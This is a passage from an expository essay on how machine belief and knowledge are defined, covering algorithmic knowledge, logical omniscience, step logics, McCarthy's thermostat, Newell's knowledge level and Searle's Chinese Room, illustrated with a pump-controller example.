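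Network designers often mean algorithmic knowledge when they say that a computer knows something. They may say that computer A should stop sending a message once it knows that B has received it. In practice, A stops when it receives an acknowledgement from B. A may already have a message from a third computer, C, that C could have sent only if B had received the original message. A then implicitly knows that B has received the original, but it keeps sending it because its program tests only for the acknowledgement.

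Security analysts need both implicit and algorithmic notions of knowledge, sometimes in the same sentence. In Pucella's example, "Alice knows that the adversary cannot compute the secret", Alice's knowledge is implicit and the adversary's is algorithmic. Suppose the adversary has intercepted three messages: the secret encrypted with one key, the key for decrypting it encrypted with a second key, and the key for decrypting the second message. The adversary needs two decryptions to get the secret, so an adversary with time for only one does not yet know it in the algorithmic sense.

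Pucella also proposes a notion of feasible knowledge, which requires the agent's algorithm to be efficient, for example by running in polynomial time. This restricts how fast the work grows as questions get larger, whereas a time limit t restricts the work on each question. A polynomial-time algorithm may exceed t when the store is very large, and an exponential-time one may finish within t when the store is small.

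### A chain of inferences

Suppose a row of relays, numbered 0 to 100, controls the station's power. Let p0 be "relay 0 is closed", p1 "relay 1 is closed", and so on. The controller stores p0 and a hundred conditionals, from "if p0, then p1" to "if p99, then p100". To answer a question about a relay, the procedure first looks in the store. If the answer is not there, it looks up the previous relay, and continues backwards until it reaches a stored fact. Each use of a conditional counts as one step, lookups don't count, and the time limit t is 5 steps.

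| Sentence | Steps if only p0 and the conditionals are stored | Believed? | Steps once p5 is also stored | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p5 | 5 | yes | 0 | yes |
| if p5, then p6 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| p6 | 6 | no | 1 | yes |
| p10 | 10 | no | 5 | yes |
| p11 | 11 | no | 6 | no |

At first, the controller believes p5 and "if p5, then p6" but not p6. It can use modus ponens, but deriving p5 takes all the steps it is allowed. Once it stores p5, it believes everything up to p10, although it has received no new information.

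The result depends on both the rules and the order in which the procedure applies them. A procedure that always started from p0 and worked forwards would spend its five steps getting to p5 again, so storing p5 would not help it reach p6. Kaplan and Schubert point out that programs rarely apply their rules exhaustively. Some control mechanism selects which rule to try next and when to stop, and under a time limit this mechanism helps to determine what the program believes.

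The example also shows a problem with predicting what another system believes. Suppose an identical controller learns that the first believes p0, the conditionals and p5. To find out whether the first also believes p10, it runs a copy of its own procedure on these sentences. The copy starts from p5 and returns "Yes". This prediction is wrong because the first controller can derive p5 but has not stored it.

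Kaplan and Schubert call this method simulative reasoning and prove that it gives only correct results if the reasoning mechanism meets three conditions:

1. Telling the mechanism something it already believes adds no beliefs and removes none.
2. Any set of beliefs it can have is one that it could reach from its starting state by accepting finitely many sentences, none of which makes it give up a belief.
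3. The order in which it receives such sentences does not affect what it believes.

The relay controller and any reasoner limited to a fixed number of uses of modus ponens violate the first condition. Kaplan and Schubert's model therefore limits belief to what a mechanism satisfying that condition can answer, and treats slower reasoning as a separate activity that can give the mechanism new beliefs. One such mechanism compares each clause of a question with the stored clauses, the same test Levesque's logic uses. This makes the beliefs of others easier to predict, but the mechanism cannot combine p0 with "if p0, then p1", so it cannot derive even p1.

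### Finding a divisor of 8051

In the second example, the system stores the rules of arithmetic, each division counts as one step, and t is 10. The number 8051 equals 83 × 97. If someone asks whether 83 divides 8051, the program does one division and answers "Yes". It therefore believes that 83 divides 8051.

If someone asks whether 8051 has any divisor other than 1 and itself, the program tries the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first that divides 8051 is 83, the 23rd prime. After ten divisions the program has reached only 29, so it answers "?". By the definition, it believes that 83 divides 8051 but not that 8051 has such a divisor, although the second follows from the first in one obvious step. This happens because the question about 83 gives the program the divisor, while the other question requires the program to find one.

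A procedure that looks for a difference of two squares would give the program both beliefs at its first attempt. The first square above 8051 is 90², or 8100, and 8100 − 8051 is 49, which is 7². So 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Both programs can have the same local data, but one has a better local algorithm.

### What a system has worked out so far

Hadley objects to this definition because a system that could answer a question within t steps might never do so if it is following other lines of thought. Drapkin and Perlis, in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics* (1986), describe what a system has derived at each moment. They object that Konolige, Levesque, and Fagin and Halpern all restrict which conclusions an agent draws but let it draw them instantly. A real agent reasons while the world changes. If Nell is tied to a railway track, a rescuer who spends hours planning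 will be too late, and may even spend too long working out that the plan takes too long.

In Drapkin and Perlis's simplest step logic, the agent starts with no beliefs. At step i it has its earlier conclusions, everything that follows from them by one use of modus ponens, and the logical axioms that use at most i connectives and only the first i basic sentences. The set of conclusions is finite at every step and grows over time. Drapkin and Perlis prove that their theory can establish, for every step and every sentence, whether the agent has derived the sentence by that step. This agent derives only logical truths, so it could not control a pump. They planned more capable agents that could reason about time and withdraw beliefs.

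Halpern and colleagues treat step logics as a special case of algorithmic knowledge. The local data are the sentences the agent has derived so far, and the local algorithm only looks them up. At first, the relay controller therefore believes only p0 and the conditionals. If it then derives and keeps one new sentence per step, it believes p1 after one step and p5 after five. Under our definition, with a limit of five steps, it would believe p5 from the start.

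The difference matters when agents rely on each other. Drapkin and Perlis imagine two agents who need to find out whether C is true. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other has done so, and stops working. Each may be right that the other could derive C in time, but neither has derived it. We can predict whether C is already available for use from what each agent has derived so far, but to predict how an agent will answer when we ask about C, we need to know what it can derive within the limit.

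Some philosophers have combined the time limit with the older view that an agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. They allow impossible worlds, in which any set of sentences can be true, even an incomplete or contradictory one. A world is compatible with the agent's beliefs if, within the limit, the agent would answer "Yes" only to sentences that are true in it and "No" only to sentences that are not. In one such world only the "Yes" sentences are true, so no other sentence is true in all compatible worlds. The agent therefore believes exactly what it would affirm within the limit. But we use the agent's answers to work out which worlds are compatible, so we cannot use those worlds to explain the answers.

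An advantage of this version is that a belief need not be expressed in words. We can replace "answers 'Yes' to φ" with "acts in a way that would serve its aims if φ were true". A baseball player may run to where the ball will land without being able to describe the place. A player who first needed three hours of calculation would not have known where it would land.

### Objections to the time limit

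*The limit is arbitrary.* Nothing in the relay example favours five steps over six, and Hadley notes that T can be arbitrarily large, which takes the definition far from ordinary usage. Stalnaker accepts that there is no natural line between easily accessible information and other information. He does not think this is serious, because what we count as belief or knowledge depends on context anyway. Klassen and colleagues also say that the effort we expect of an agent depends on context, and they use an unlimited series of levels of belief instead of choosing one. For a controller, the task often sets the limit. If the relief valve must open within two seconds of a pressure rise, we need to know what the program can work out in that time.

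Every realistic definition must allow gaps somewhere like this one, in which the controller believes p5 and "if p5, then p6" but not p6, odd as that may seem. If the controller believed everything that follows in one inference from its beliefs, it would believe p2 because it believes p1, then p3, and so on up to p100. If its inference rules were also complete, it would be logically omniscient by the same argument.

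If the time limit t is measured in seconds, moving the program to a faster computer gives it new beliefs without any new information. We can avoid this by counting computation steps instead. Rewriting the program can still change its beliefs, as the two ways of factoring 8051 show, but then the procedure has changed too. Sometimes we should still use seconds, because a faster pump controller, for example, can act on more conclusions before the tank bursts.

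Klassen and colleagues measure effort by how deeply an agent must split cases, rather than by seconds or individual inferences. Suppose a controller stores "pump 1 or pump 2 is running", "if pump 1 is running, the power is on" and "if pump 2 is running, the power is on". To conclude that the power is on, the controller considers what follows if pump 1 is running and what follows if it is not. This is one split, so the conclusion is at level 1.

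Conclusions that need no case splitting are at level 0, including every sentence from p1 to p100 in the relay example, so the two measures disagree about p100. Case splitting is the better measure if we want to separate routine inference from search, which can double the work with every split. It is the worse measure if a hundred routine inferences would take too long.

*Asking a question can change what a system believes.* If the relay controller stores its answers, asking it about p5 leads it to believe p10. An engineer who asks about p10 first gets "?", but one who asks about p5 and then p10 gets "Yes" both times. This does not make the definition inconsistent, because the definition concerns what the procedure would answer from its present state. With a program, we can avoid the change by copying the whole state and questioning the copy. We cannot do this with people, so it is harder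 to find out what they believed before we asked.

The second example raises a harder version of the objection. The program answers correctly about 83 only because the question mentions 83. If nobody mentions it, the program will not use the fact that 83 divides 8051, so it seems wrong to say that it already believes this. We can meet the objection by considering only questions that the system's own program checks. Halpern and colleagues take a similar step when they discuss programs that contain tests for knowledge. Such a program has finitely many tests, so its algorithm needs to give definite answers only to those tests, and only in the states where the program reaches them. If the pump program checks r before deciding about the relief valve, r qualifies. The program for 8051 does not check 83 until it has tried 22 smaller primes.

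*A stored sentence may take too long to find.* Suppose a system has ten million stored sentences in no particular order, and t allows a thousand comparisons. By the first condition, it believes all ten million, but it may answer "?" about most of them. If the sentences were sorted alphabetically, a binary search would need at most 24 comparisons, but we cannot assume that every store is so well organised. It is better to drop the first condition and require an answer within t steps for belief in any sentence, stored or not. This agrees with algorithmic knowledge, which depends only on the algorithm's answer. It also gives Doyle's result for the cancelled assumption about valve 4, if the procedure checks the fault report before it answers. We can still say that the system stores the sentences it cannot find in time.

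### Having a belief and being ready to form one

A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that adults believe a vast number of things but can think about only a few at once. This does not settle whether people also believe things that they have never thought about or stored, which philosophers call tacit beliefs. Our definition is close to an idea that William Lycan, Hartry Field and Daniel Dennett have all discussed, that a person tacitly believes what follows quickly or obviously from the beliefs their mind stores.

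Robert Audi argued in 1994 that we should distinguish beliefs a person has but is not thinking about from dispositions to form beliefs. Someone may know the digit-sum rule for divisibility by 3 but never have considered 214. If asked about it, they add 2, 1 and 4, get 7, and say that 214 is not divisible by 3. It seems more accurate to say that they were disposed to form this belief than that they had it all along. If Audi is right, the second condition of our definition wrongly counts dispositions to form beliefs as beliefs.

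The objection is clearly correct when the system must gather new information to answer. Suppose the pump controller has not read the sensor on valve 3 today, but could read it in two steps. If someone asks whether the valve is shut, the controller reads the sensor and answers "Yes" within the limit. It did not believe the valve was shut before the question, because it did not have the information. We should therefore require the procedure to use only what the system already holds, as Halpern and colleagues do by giving the algorithm only the sentence and the local data.

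The case of 214 is different because the person needs no new information. The reply depends on what we want to explain. If a controller can derive r in two steps whenever its program needs it, and two steps are fast enough, the relief valve opens just as it would if r were stored, so we can treat the two controllers alike when predicting the valve's behaviour. We can't when planning a correction, because deleting q removes r only from the controller that derives it. Audi's distinction therefore corresponds to a real difference between programs, and Doyle's terms "manifest" and "constructive" let us keep the distinction while counting both kinds as beliefs.

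Some logicians say that an agent explicitly knows only what is immediately available for action, without any computation. They call whatever it must still compute, however quickly, implicit, including most of what Halpern and colleagues call algorithmic knowledge. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can say how many steps an answer needs. But a limit of zero steps would exclude even stored sentences, because a computer needs time to look them up, so counting them as explicit already requires a limit above zero. Calling everything else implicit would also group r, which the controller can derive in two steps, with theorems that no computer could ever derive.

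## What a definition of machine belief should track

Very different formal models can describe the same agent, so logicians cannot settle these disagreements by finding the one model that fits real agents. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem about four approaches: lists of stored sentences, awareness, algorithmic knowledge and impossible worlds. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the world, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F.

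### One world is enough

The proof uses a single ordinary world w in which the description is true. Let F be the pump controller's three stored sentences: p, q and "if p and q, then r".

- *Stored sentences:* the list at w is F.
- *Awareness:* no world is compatible with the agent's information, and the awareness set at w is F. The agent then implicitly believes everything, so it explicitly believes exactly F.
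- *Algorithmic knowledge:* the algorithm answers "Yes" to the sentences in F and to nothing else.
- *Impossible worlds:* the agent considers just one world, an impossible one in which only the sentences in F are true.

Each time, we have only written F into the model under another name. We could do the same for a controller that also believes r, or for one that believes both r and "not r" but not p, so the models don't explain why a controller has the beliefs it has. Halpern and Pucella show that the only formulas true in all of these models are those that follow from propositional logic when we treat every statement about belief as a basic sentence, so the models also share no principle about belief.

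The equivalence fails once we require the agent to consider at least one ordinary possible world. This requirement does not affect lists or algorithms, because those definitions of belief do not involve worlds. In the other two kinds of model, all the agent's beliefs must now be true together in some possible world, so the agent cannot believe both q and "not q".

Awareness models and impossible-worlds models also differ on beliefs about beliefs. In an awareness model, an agent can believe that it believes p without believing p, because its awareness set can contain "I believe p" and leave out p. This cannot happen in an impossible-worlds model, because "I believe p" is true at a possible world only if p is true in every world the agent considers, and in that case the agent believes p.

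Probability widens the gap. A modeller has to assign probabilities to some worlds, so the proof's trick of having no compatible worlds is no longer available. In an awareness model, equivalent sentences always get the same probability, and the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, whatever the agent is aware of. With impossible worlds, a sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1. Carol, who gives X and Y 0.3 each but "X or Y" 0.8, therefore has no awareness model, but three worlds are enough to describe her if one of them is impossible:

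| World | Probability | X | Y | "X or Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3 | true | true | true |
| second | 0.5 | not true | not true | true |
| third | 0.2 | not true | not true | not true |

The second world is the impossible one, since "X or Y" is true there and neither X nor Y is.

### Choosing a model by the cause of the failure

Halpern and Pucella advise modellers to ask why an agent falls short of logical omniscience, and they describe three causes.

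Awareness sets based on vocabulary suit cases where an agent lacks a concept, and such a model is no harder to build than an ordinary possible-worlds model.

If an agent lacks computing power and the modeller knows which algorithm it runs, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. The pump controller that has not yet applied its rule is an example. A modeller who doesn't know the algorithm can use an awareness model instead. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but doesn't know what method Eve uses. Alice can model Eve as aware of the content in some worlds and not in others, and assign a probability to each group of worlds.

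Finally, an agent may be mistaken about what is possible. Suppose Alice does not know whether a large number n is prime. It seems natural to describe her as considering two cases, one of which is mathematically impossible. An awareness model could contain only the true case and make her unaware of the sentence "n is prime". That would represent her as unable to compute the answer, but not as thinking that n might be composite, which impossible worlds represent directly.

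The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest generating them from a rough description and removing those that fail a simple test. If Alice cares about ten numbers, we start with 2¹⁰ worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. Only one labelling is correct. When she works out that the first number is prime, we remove the half of the worlds in which it is labelled composite.

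This advice helps a modeller who already has some idea of what the agent believes. Parikh complains that much of the literature has no account of where that idea should come from. Logicians start with a system that makes agents omniscient and then adjust it with awareness or limits on computation, but they give no criterion for measuring what someone believes. Researchers have in fact proposed several criteria, based on what the system stores, what information the machine's state contains, what an observer can predict, or what the system can act on.

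### What the store contains

If beliefs are stored sentences, they are causes that an engineer can find and change. For example, the engineer can find the sentence that made a relief valve open, delete it, and work out what the program will do next. A belief can also exist without showing in behaviour. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) gives the example of someone who thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. McCarthy also imagines a determined behaviourist who tries to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its behaviour. The behaviourist would make no progress, whereas someone who supposed that the machine had a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure could make predictions and test them.

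Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, explains that a data structure represents something only because all the procedures that process it do so in ways that fit an interpretation. We therefore cannot tell which sentences a memory contains by examining the memory alone. Hadley's repair is consistent with this, since it counts a sentence as a belief only if the agent is willing to use it as a premise.

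A more serious objection is that some believers may store no sentences. Parikh cites the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who described a thirsty man and his dog in a desert, reacting the same way to a mirage. It is hard to deny that both falsely believe they are seeing water. Someone who holds that beliefs are stored sentences must either deny this or suppose that the dog has something like sentences in its brain.

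### Information in the machine's state

Pucella contrasts definitions based on stored data structures with Stanley Rosenschein's *situated automata* approach of the mid-1980s, which defines a machine's knowledge as the information its state carries. A state carries the information that φ if φ is true whenever the machine is in that state.

Halpern and colleagues use the same idea for networks of computers. They call a complete possible history of the network a run. A computer in a given local state knows φ if φ is true whenever the computer is in that state, in any run. This is the external notion of knowledge, which a designer ascribes to the computer.

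Suppose an engineer replaces the pump controller with a relay that closes only when pump 1 is drawing current and a switch on valve 3 indicates that the valve is shut. The relay stores no sentences. But if the parts never fail, pump 1 is running and valve 3 is shut whenever the relay is closed. If the pressure always rises under those conditions, the closed relay carries the information that the pressure is rising. The engineer can then prove that it is a suitable signal for opening the relief valve without asking how a relay represents pressure.

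A state can never carry false information in this sense, so the approach describes knowledge better than belief. Suppose the switch on valve 3 sometimes sticks. If the engineer's model includes runs in which it sticks, the relay can be closed while the valve is open, so a closed relay does not carry the information that the valve is shut, even on days when the switch works. If the model leaves those runs out, a closed relay does carry that information, but the model no longer covers days when the switch sticks.

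We can allow for false beliefs by using only the normal runs to decide what each state means, while still letting abnormal runs occur. When the switch sticks, the closed relay falsely indicates that the valve is shut. But to call some runs normal, we have to judge how the device is supposed to work, and we cannot determine that from its state.

### Usefulness to an observer

McCarthy held that an observer can legitimately ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps the observer understand, predict or repair the machine.

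Someone with the complete program could in principle predict its behaviour without mentioning belief, but McCarthy argues that we usually cannot observe the program's current state, and that a simulation of the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. Faults are also easier to find if we think in terms of beliefs. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system refuses to run someone's program, it may believe that the user has just had a turn, or that the user's quota is exhausted. A technician can often test these hypotheses with little understanding of how the system works inside.

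McCarthy proposes criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's possible states, rather than defining belief by behaviour alone. In a good assignment, the beliefs are mostly consistent, include obvious consequences of one another, and change in reasonable ways as new inputs arrive. The assignment should also fit what the machine does, so that it mostly acts in ways it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments account equally well for the machine, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, which is why we assign no beliefs to stones.

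More than one assignment of beliefs to a machine might satisfy a definition. McCarthy compares the problem to solving a cryptogram. Solvers never prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two unless the message is very short. The comparison suggests that a complicated machine will rarely have two acceptable assignments, but that there may be no fact about which beliefs a very simple machine has.

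Allen Newell, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent in order to compute its behaviour from the *principle of rationality*. Under this principle, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. The definition does not specify how the agent holds its knowledge, and Newell accepts that an agent then knows everything that follows from the knowledge it has.

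Newell defends this as an approximation. It correctly predicts that people can find the way to their own bedroom, but not what they can tell us about unfamiliar axioms after a few minutes. To explain such failures, we have to look at the agent's data structures and procedures. Sometimes we can't predict what an agent will do even when we know everything it knows and wants. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides the rival her lover would have to marry, but we can't tell from her knowledge which door she will point to.

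Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a similar strategy. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way is a believer. Newell also claims that knowledge belongs to a level of computer systems as real as their circuits or programs.

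Parikh defines belief formally for creatures without language. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every normal circumstance in which its current plan would work. Under this definition, a dog digging for a bone believes that there is a bone underground and that the ground is soft enough to dig. Within a single plan, these beliefs include all their logical consequences. Different plans can still conflict, as when someone drives a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday and then schedules a meeting for three days later that the colleague must attend.

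Parikh adds a second notion for agents that use sentences. If an agent's plan includes the step "if φ, do A; otherwise, do B", and the agent does A, it believes φ. Both notions rely on assumptions about what the agent wants. For example, a person who leaves an umbrella at home may believe it is dry outside, or may like getting wet.

Even when we know a system's goal, we can infer the wrong belief from its behaviour. Suppose the pump controller is meant to protect the tank but leaves the relief valve shut because it has not yet derived r, that the pressure is rising. Leaving the valve shut protects the tank only if the pressure is not rising, so by Parikh's first notion the controller believes "not r". But it has no view about the pressure, and its stored sentences imply r. We have to look inside the program to distinguish a false belief from an unfinished calculation.

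### What the system can act on

Halpern and colleagues point out that an agent can base its actions only on what it knows explicitly, not on whatever knowledge its designer ascribes to it. A designer may write a program with the instruction "if you know r, open the relief valve", but a computer cannot run it without a procedure for testing whether it knows r. Algorithmic knowledge depends on the answer that procedure gives, so it explains the failure that Parikh's first notion misdescribes. The valve stays shut because the test for r returned "?", and the controller does not believe "not r".

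One choice the definition leaves to the modeller is how to divide the machine's state into data and algorithm. Halpern and colleagues note that we can treat a cryptographic key as data or as part of the decryption procedure. If only one of two computers has the key, we can describe them as having different information, or as having the same information but different algorithms.

The other choice is which procedure to count as the machine's own. Suppose the pump controller has a help screen that derives r and displays "Yes" when an engineer asks about the pressure, but the routine that operates the relief valve never uses its output. The controller has algorithmic knowledge of r if we count the help screen's procedure, but not if we count the valve routine's. We need the valve routine's procedure to predict what the valve will do, so a definition based on action has to name the part of the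 system that acts.

### A thermostat, a lookup table and a slow program

The proposals give different results for three test systems: a simple mechanical thermostat, a table listing an action for every combination of sensor readings, and a pair of programs that store the same sentences but reason at different speeds.

| What belief depends on | Mechanical thermostat | Table of actions | Fast and slow programs |
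|---|---|---|---|
| the store | no beliefs | no beliefs about the pumps | same beliefs |
| information in the state | beliefs about the room and perhaps the heating | same as any controller with those readings | same beliefs about the tank |
| usefulness to an observer | three beliefs, according to McCarthy | same as any program that behaves alike, if only behaviour counts | same for Newell |
| what the system can act on | whatever its mechanism tests | whatever a lookup can answer | different beliefs |

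McCarthy's example thermostat turns the heating on when the room is one degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it the beliefs "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls this ascription an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers.

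Searle's mockery is not an argument against McCarthy's thermostat example, and McCarthy had already admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that the example was partly a provocation. McCarthy also defends the example on the grounds that the same beliefs describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature. The stored-sentence definition treats a digital thermostat that records the temperature differently from one that relies on a bending metal strip, although both may control a room's temperature equally well.

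The thermostat example also confirms the worry about short cryptograms. McCarthy mentions another assignment, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He does not know which is better.

McCarthy denies that the thermostat has any opinion about whether the heating is on. The information approach can give a different answer. If the wiring never fails in any run the designer considers, and the heating responds at once, the heating is on whenever the thermostat calls for it, so the thermostat's state also carries the information that the heating is on.

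McCarthy wants to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires, because saying so would help someone repair it. The thermostat can no longer affect the room, so this ascription depends on its mechanism and not on any result it achieves. The mechanism can still test the temperature, so the thermostat also knows this under the definition of algorithmic knowledge.

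In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. In a smaller example, a pumping station has 20 sensors, each either on or off, and a table with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows gives the right position of the relief valve for every combination. The table can control the valve exactly as a program with rules would, but its rows are instructions, like the separate print commands in Brachman and Levesque's first colour program, and none of them states that a pump is running.

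If only behaviour matters, the table and the rule program have the same beliefs. Newell gives a reason to doubt that a table could match a more capable agent. We can ask endless questions about a chess position, such as whether the queen can take a pawn now, on the next move, or if the bishop moves. An observer who does not know how the agent works cannot limit the questions the agent could use to choose a move, so Newell concludes that a table of its knowledge would have to be infinite. This argument does not apply to the pumping station, where a finite table covers every case.

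The rule program is easier to repair than the table. Suppose it opens the relief valve whenever p and q are true, and engineers discover that the valve should stay shut if valve 4 is open. They can add one condition to one rule, but in the table they must change all 2¹⁷ (131,072) rows in which p and q are true and valve 4 is open. An observer who cares about repairing the machines, as McCarthy did, has good reason to describe them differently.

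A machine might instead look up its answers in a table. If the table lists r with the answer "Yes", the machine returns "Yes" without any inference, so it has algorithmic knowledge of r. Such a table implements the set F from Halpern and Pucella's theorem. Their models record only which sentences the agent believes, so they do not show whether the agent looks up an answer or works it out.

Suppose the tank will burst in ten minutes. Two controllers store the same sentences, and so carry the same information about the tank, but one derives r in a second and the other takes an hour. Newell would ascribe the same knowledge to both, because the knowledge level leaves out how an agent processes its knowledge.

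Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses Newell's idea to separate programs that only become more efficient from programs whose knowledge changes. By this standard, an engineer who speeds up the slow controller doesn't change what it knows about the tank. This is sensible as an account of learning, but Newell's principle also wrongly predicts that the slow controller will open the relief valve in time, as the fast one does.

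With a ten-minute limit, only the fast controller believes r, which gives the right prediction. Likewise, according to Halpern and colleagues, someone who sends an encrypted message may be sure that an opponent has the encrypted text but not the key, but unsure whether the opponent has an algorithm that can break the code. A definition that ignores algorithms cannot express this uncertainty.

### Disagreements about purpose and disagreements about belief

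Hadley argued in 1989 that AI researchers who seem to disagree about belief are sometimes only building tools for different jobs. Hadley distinguished six uses of the word:

1. A belief is a sentence in the agent's belief base.
2. A belief is the thought that a sentence expresses, so different sentences can express the same belief.
3. A belief is information. An agent believes S if S is in its base or is logically equivalent to a sentence there.
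4. An agent believes S if S is in its base or follows from sentences there in a logic that allows fast inference.
5. A belief is anything that the agent has stored or could prove within a time limit.
6. Belief is a degree of confidence. Peter Cheeseman, for example, treated it as a subjective estimate of how probable a sentence is.

According to Hadley, the third, fourth and fifth uses are compatible if researchers intend them only as tools. For example, the pump controller believes its reversed rule, "if p and not r, then not q", in the third sense because the rule is equivalent to a stored sentence. It does not believe r in that sense, because r has no stored equivalent. If the controller can only apply rules forwards and has enough time, it believes r, but not the reversed rule, in the fifth sense. An engineer who needs the third sense to check whether two databases word the same rule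 differently does not disagree with one who needs the fifth to predict what the relief valve will do.

Probabilistic beliefs can also be explicit or implicit, so they don't need a separate definition. Hadley finds it odd to say that we believe something we consider only 15% likely, though we may believe that it is 15% likely. If believing that estimate meant assigning it a probability too, we would need a further estimate for that one, and so on without end. At some point the agent must record an estimate, such as "r is 80% likely", without assigning a probability to the estimate itself. We can then ask whether the agent believes only the estimates it has recorded, which is explicit belief, or also their consequences, which is implicit belief.

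Several of the disputes above are also about what the definition is for. Halpern and colleagues use designer-ascribed knowledge to analyse a system and algorithmic knowledge to program it. Whether the slow controller believes r depends on whether we want to describe its information or predict what it does before the tank bursts. The choice of a time limit and the choice among Halpern and Pucella's models also depend on the purpose.

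Supporters of the second use, by contrast, are trying to say what belief really is. They disagree even about which facts a theory should explain, and choosing an application would not settle that disagreement. G. E. Moore held that someone can believe that Mary has a brother without believing that she has a male sibling, because "male sibling" analyses the concept of a brother and "brother" does not. According to Hadley, Moore could still accept that "tadpoles swim" and "polliwogs swim" express one belief, since neither word is more explicit than the other.

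A dispute over logical omniscience can concern whether a theory of belief fits our intuitions or whether it is practical, and Hadley complains that researchers often leave unclear which they mean. They reject a rival's theory as counterintuitive, but defend the oddities of their own by saying it is only meant to be practical. Hadley finds this puzzling in work on fast logics, which already treat many sentences as beliefs even though the agent has never considered them and is only entitled to conclude them. If "belief" includes such sentences, logical omniscience is no longer obviously false.

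If supporters of fast logics object to omniscience because computing every consequence takes too long, they should show that agents never need slower reasoning. Hadley doubts that they can, because at the time nobody had shown that fast methods were enough for automated planning or programming. A mathematician who proves a theorem by induction also comes to believe it, even if a fast logic could not reproduce the proof.

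The dispute over the thermostat is mostly substantive. McCarthy and Searle could agree to use different words for the states of thermostats and the beliefs of people, and agree on every prediction about the heating, but still disagree about whether those states and beliefs are of the same general kind. Likewise, someone who thinks belief requires sentences and someone who thinks the dog believes it sees water in the mirage can both predict that the dog will run towards it, and still disagree about whether it has a belief.

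## Whether a system that stores a belief knows it

Two engineers can agree that the pump controller believes q, "valve 3 is shut", and still disagree about whether it knows q. Someone who thinks it does might argue like this, for any stored sentence φ:

1. The system stores φ.
2. It believes what it stores in this way.
3. φ is true.
4. The belief is well founded.
5. Therefore, the system knows φ.

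The argument also assumes that a true, well-founded belief is always knowledge.

### Storing and believing

A printed encyclopaedia stores many sentences but believes none of them, so premise 2 does not hold for every kind of storage. The encyclopaedia fails Hadley's test for a belief base because it makes no plans in which it could use a sentence as a premise.

That test also requires the agent to be able to interpret the sentence, which is harder. For more on interpretation, Hadley refers readers to the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could ever be enough for it. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does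 not say so.

Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying each one only by its shape. He does not know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it does not understand the stories either.

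By this argument, q means something to the engineers who wrote the pump program and nothing to the controller. Searle grants that people say things like "The door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", but considers this a metaphor. He thinks we find it natural to describe our tools as if they had minds because they extend our purposes. If Searle is right, premise 2 fails for any system that is said to have beliefs only because it runs a certain program.

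One reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rule book and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still would not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes another reply, which David Cole and others have developed. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers come from the program and its database and don't describe Searle, the man in the room. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand them isn't evidence that no one else does. This is a good objection to Searle's inference,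 but it doesn't show that anyone understands the questions.

According to the reply that best fits the pump controller, Searle is right that a program confined to a computer cannot know what words mean, but a robot with cameras and limbs could, because it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one, much as a child does. Searle responds by again imagining himself inside the system. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before.

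Each position is partly right. Suppose a gardener uses the pump program in a greenhouse, connecting the input for p to a heater, the input for q to a roof vent and the output to a fan. The program runs the same steps as before, but q now depends on the vent. Searle is therefore right that the program alone does not make q a sentence about a valve. But the wiring ties q to a particular valve or vent, whatever the programmers intended.

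Whether this is enough for belief depends on the standard we use. Searle means beliefs that can be hesitant, dogmatic or superstitious, and no wiring would make q any of these. Hadley requires only that an agent can draw consequences that bear on its experience. The controller comes close to this if it derives r, "the tank pressure is rising", and compares it with a pressure gauge. The rest of the argument from storage to knowledge matters only if we accept a standard closer to Hadley's.

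### Otto's notebook and the unconfident student

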